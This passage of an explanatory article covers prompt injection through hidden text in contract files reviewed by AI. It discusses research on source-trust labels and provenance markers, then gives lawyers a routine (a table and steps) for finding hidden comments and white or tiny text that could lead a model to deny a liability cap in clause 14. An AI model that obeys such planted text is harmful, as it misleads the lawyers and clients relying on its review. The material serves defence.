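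With the system, the model also credited a less trusted source in 92% of cases where only that source contained a relevant fact, up from none without the system. When sources conflicted, the model followed the more trusted one. A contract review system could rank the visible agreement above comments and hidden text, and then attribute the claim about the cap to the supplier instead of stating it as fact.

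Shkolnikov tested only one model and no contracts. He proves that untrusted text cannot authorise an action such as sending an email, but the proof does not cover what the model writes, so it does not rule out a wrong answer about clause 14. The only evidence on the model's answers is the measured rates.

Some researchers want to build source labels into the model. *LTBD* (2026) trains special markers whose meaning does not depend on their visible text, and reports that forging them gave an attacker almost no advantage. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes attaching an origin label to text throughout the model's computation, so that the model does not have to infer authority from wording. A contract review vendor that rents a model from another company probably cannot make such changes and has to rely on labels in the prompt.

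### A routine for an incoming draft

No single defence covers every channel, but a lawyer can combine several. The steps below can interrupt the attack on clause 14 at different points.

| Step | Link it can break | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original and work on a copy | None, but it preserves evidence | Everything, if the lawyer stops here |
| Reveal and read hidden content | Word hides the text from the lawyer | Channels that the lawyer does not open or Word does not detect |
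| Compare the extracted text with the rendered page | The extractor passes the text to the model | Text at the edge of legibility, and anything an agent reads directly from the file |
| Check each answer against the contract | Nobody catches the wrong answer | Matters that nobody asked about |

None of these steps changes how the model responds to the text it receives. Labels may, but the vendor has to add them.

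The buyer's lawyer first saves the supplier's file unchanged, along with the email it came in. Where bar opinions restrict the examination of metadata, the lawyer should check the local rule before going further. In a copy, the lawyer shows all tracked changes, opens the list of all comments and reads the document properties. Office Watch's *Two ways to Find & Remove Hidden Text in Word* explains how to reveal and search for text formatted as hidden. Setting all the text in the copy to black at a normal size should expose much of the white or tiny text that the Document Inspector misses. The lawyer can then run the Document Inspector to see which categories of hidden content it finds, without removing anything yet.

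If this turns up a resolved comment claiming that the parties have dropped the cap, the lawyer can ask the supplier to explain the claim. The comment may have been left in innocently from an earlier round, so it does not prove bad faith.

Comparing the extracted text with the page is harder, because most products do not show the text that the model receives. The lawyer can ask the vendor for that text, or for a written description of how the product handles hidden text. The lawyer can also run a common extractor on the file, but the result may differ if the vendor uses another one. Another test is to ask the system the same question about the original and a cleaned copy. If it finds no cap in the original but cites clause 14 in the copy, something removed in the cleaning probably affected the answer. If the answers match, hidden text may still have affected both, because the cleaning may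 have missed it.

Finally, the lawyer checks the answers against the contract as Word displays it. When the system cites a clause, the lawyer should find those words on the visible page. An answer that there is no cap may cite nothing, so the lawyer can check it by searching the contract for "liability" and related terms, looking through the headings, and reading the sections where a cap would normally appear. Clause 14 is in ordinary type, so this should find it whether the wrong answer came from a hidden instruction, a hidden claim, a faulty extractor or a mistake by the model.

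At the rate in *ContractEval*, a review covering all 41 types of clause would produce roughly 29 negative answers per contract. A lawyer without time to check them all could start with the clauses whose absence would change the price, the insurance or the decision to sign. For the buyer of components, the liability cap would be one of the first to check.
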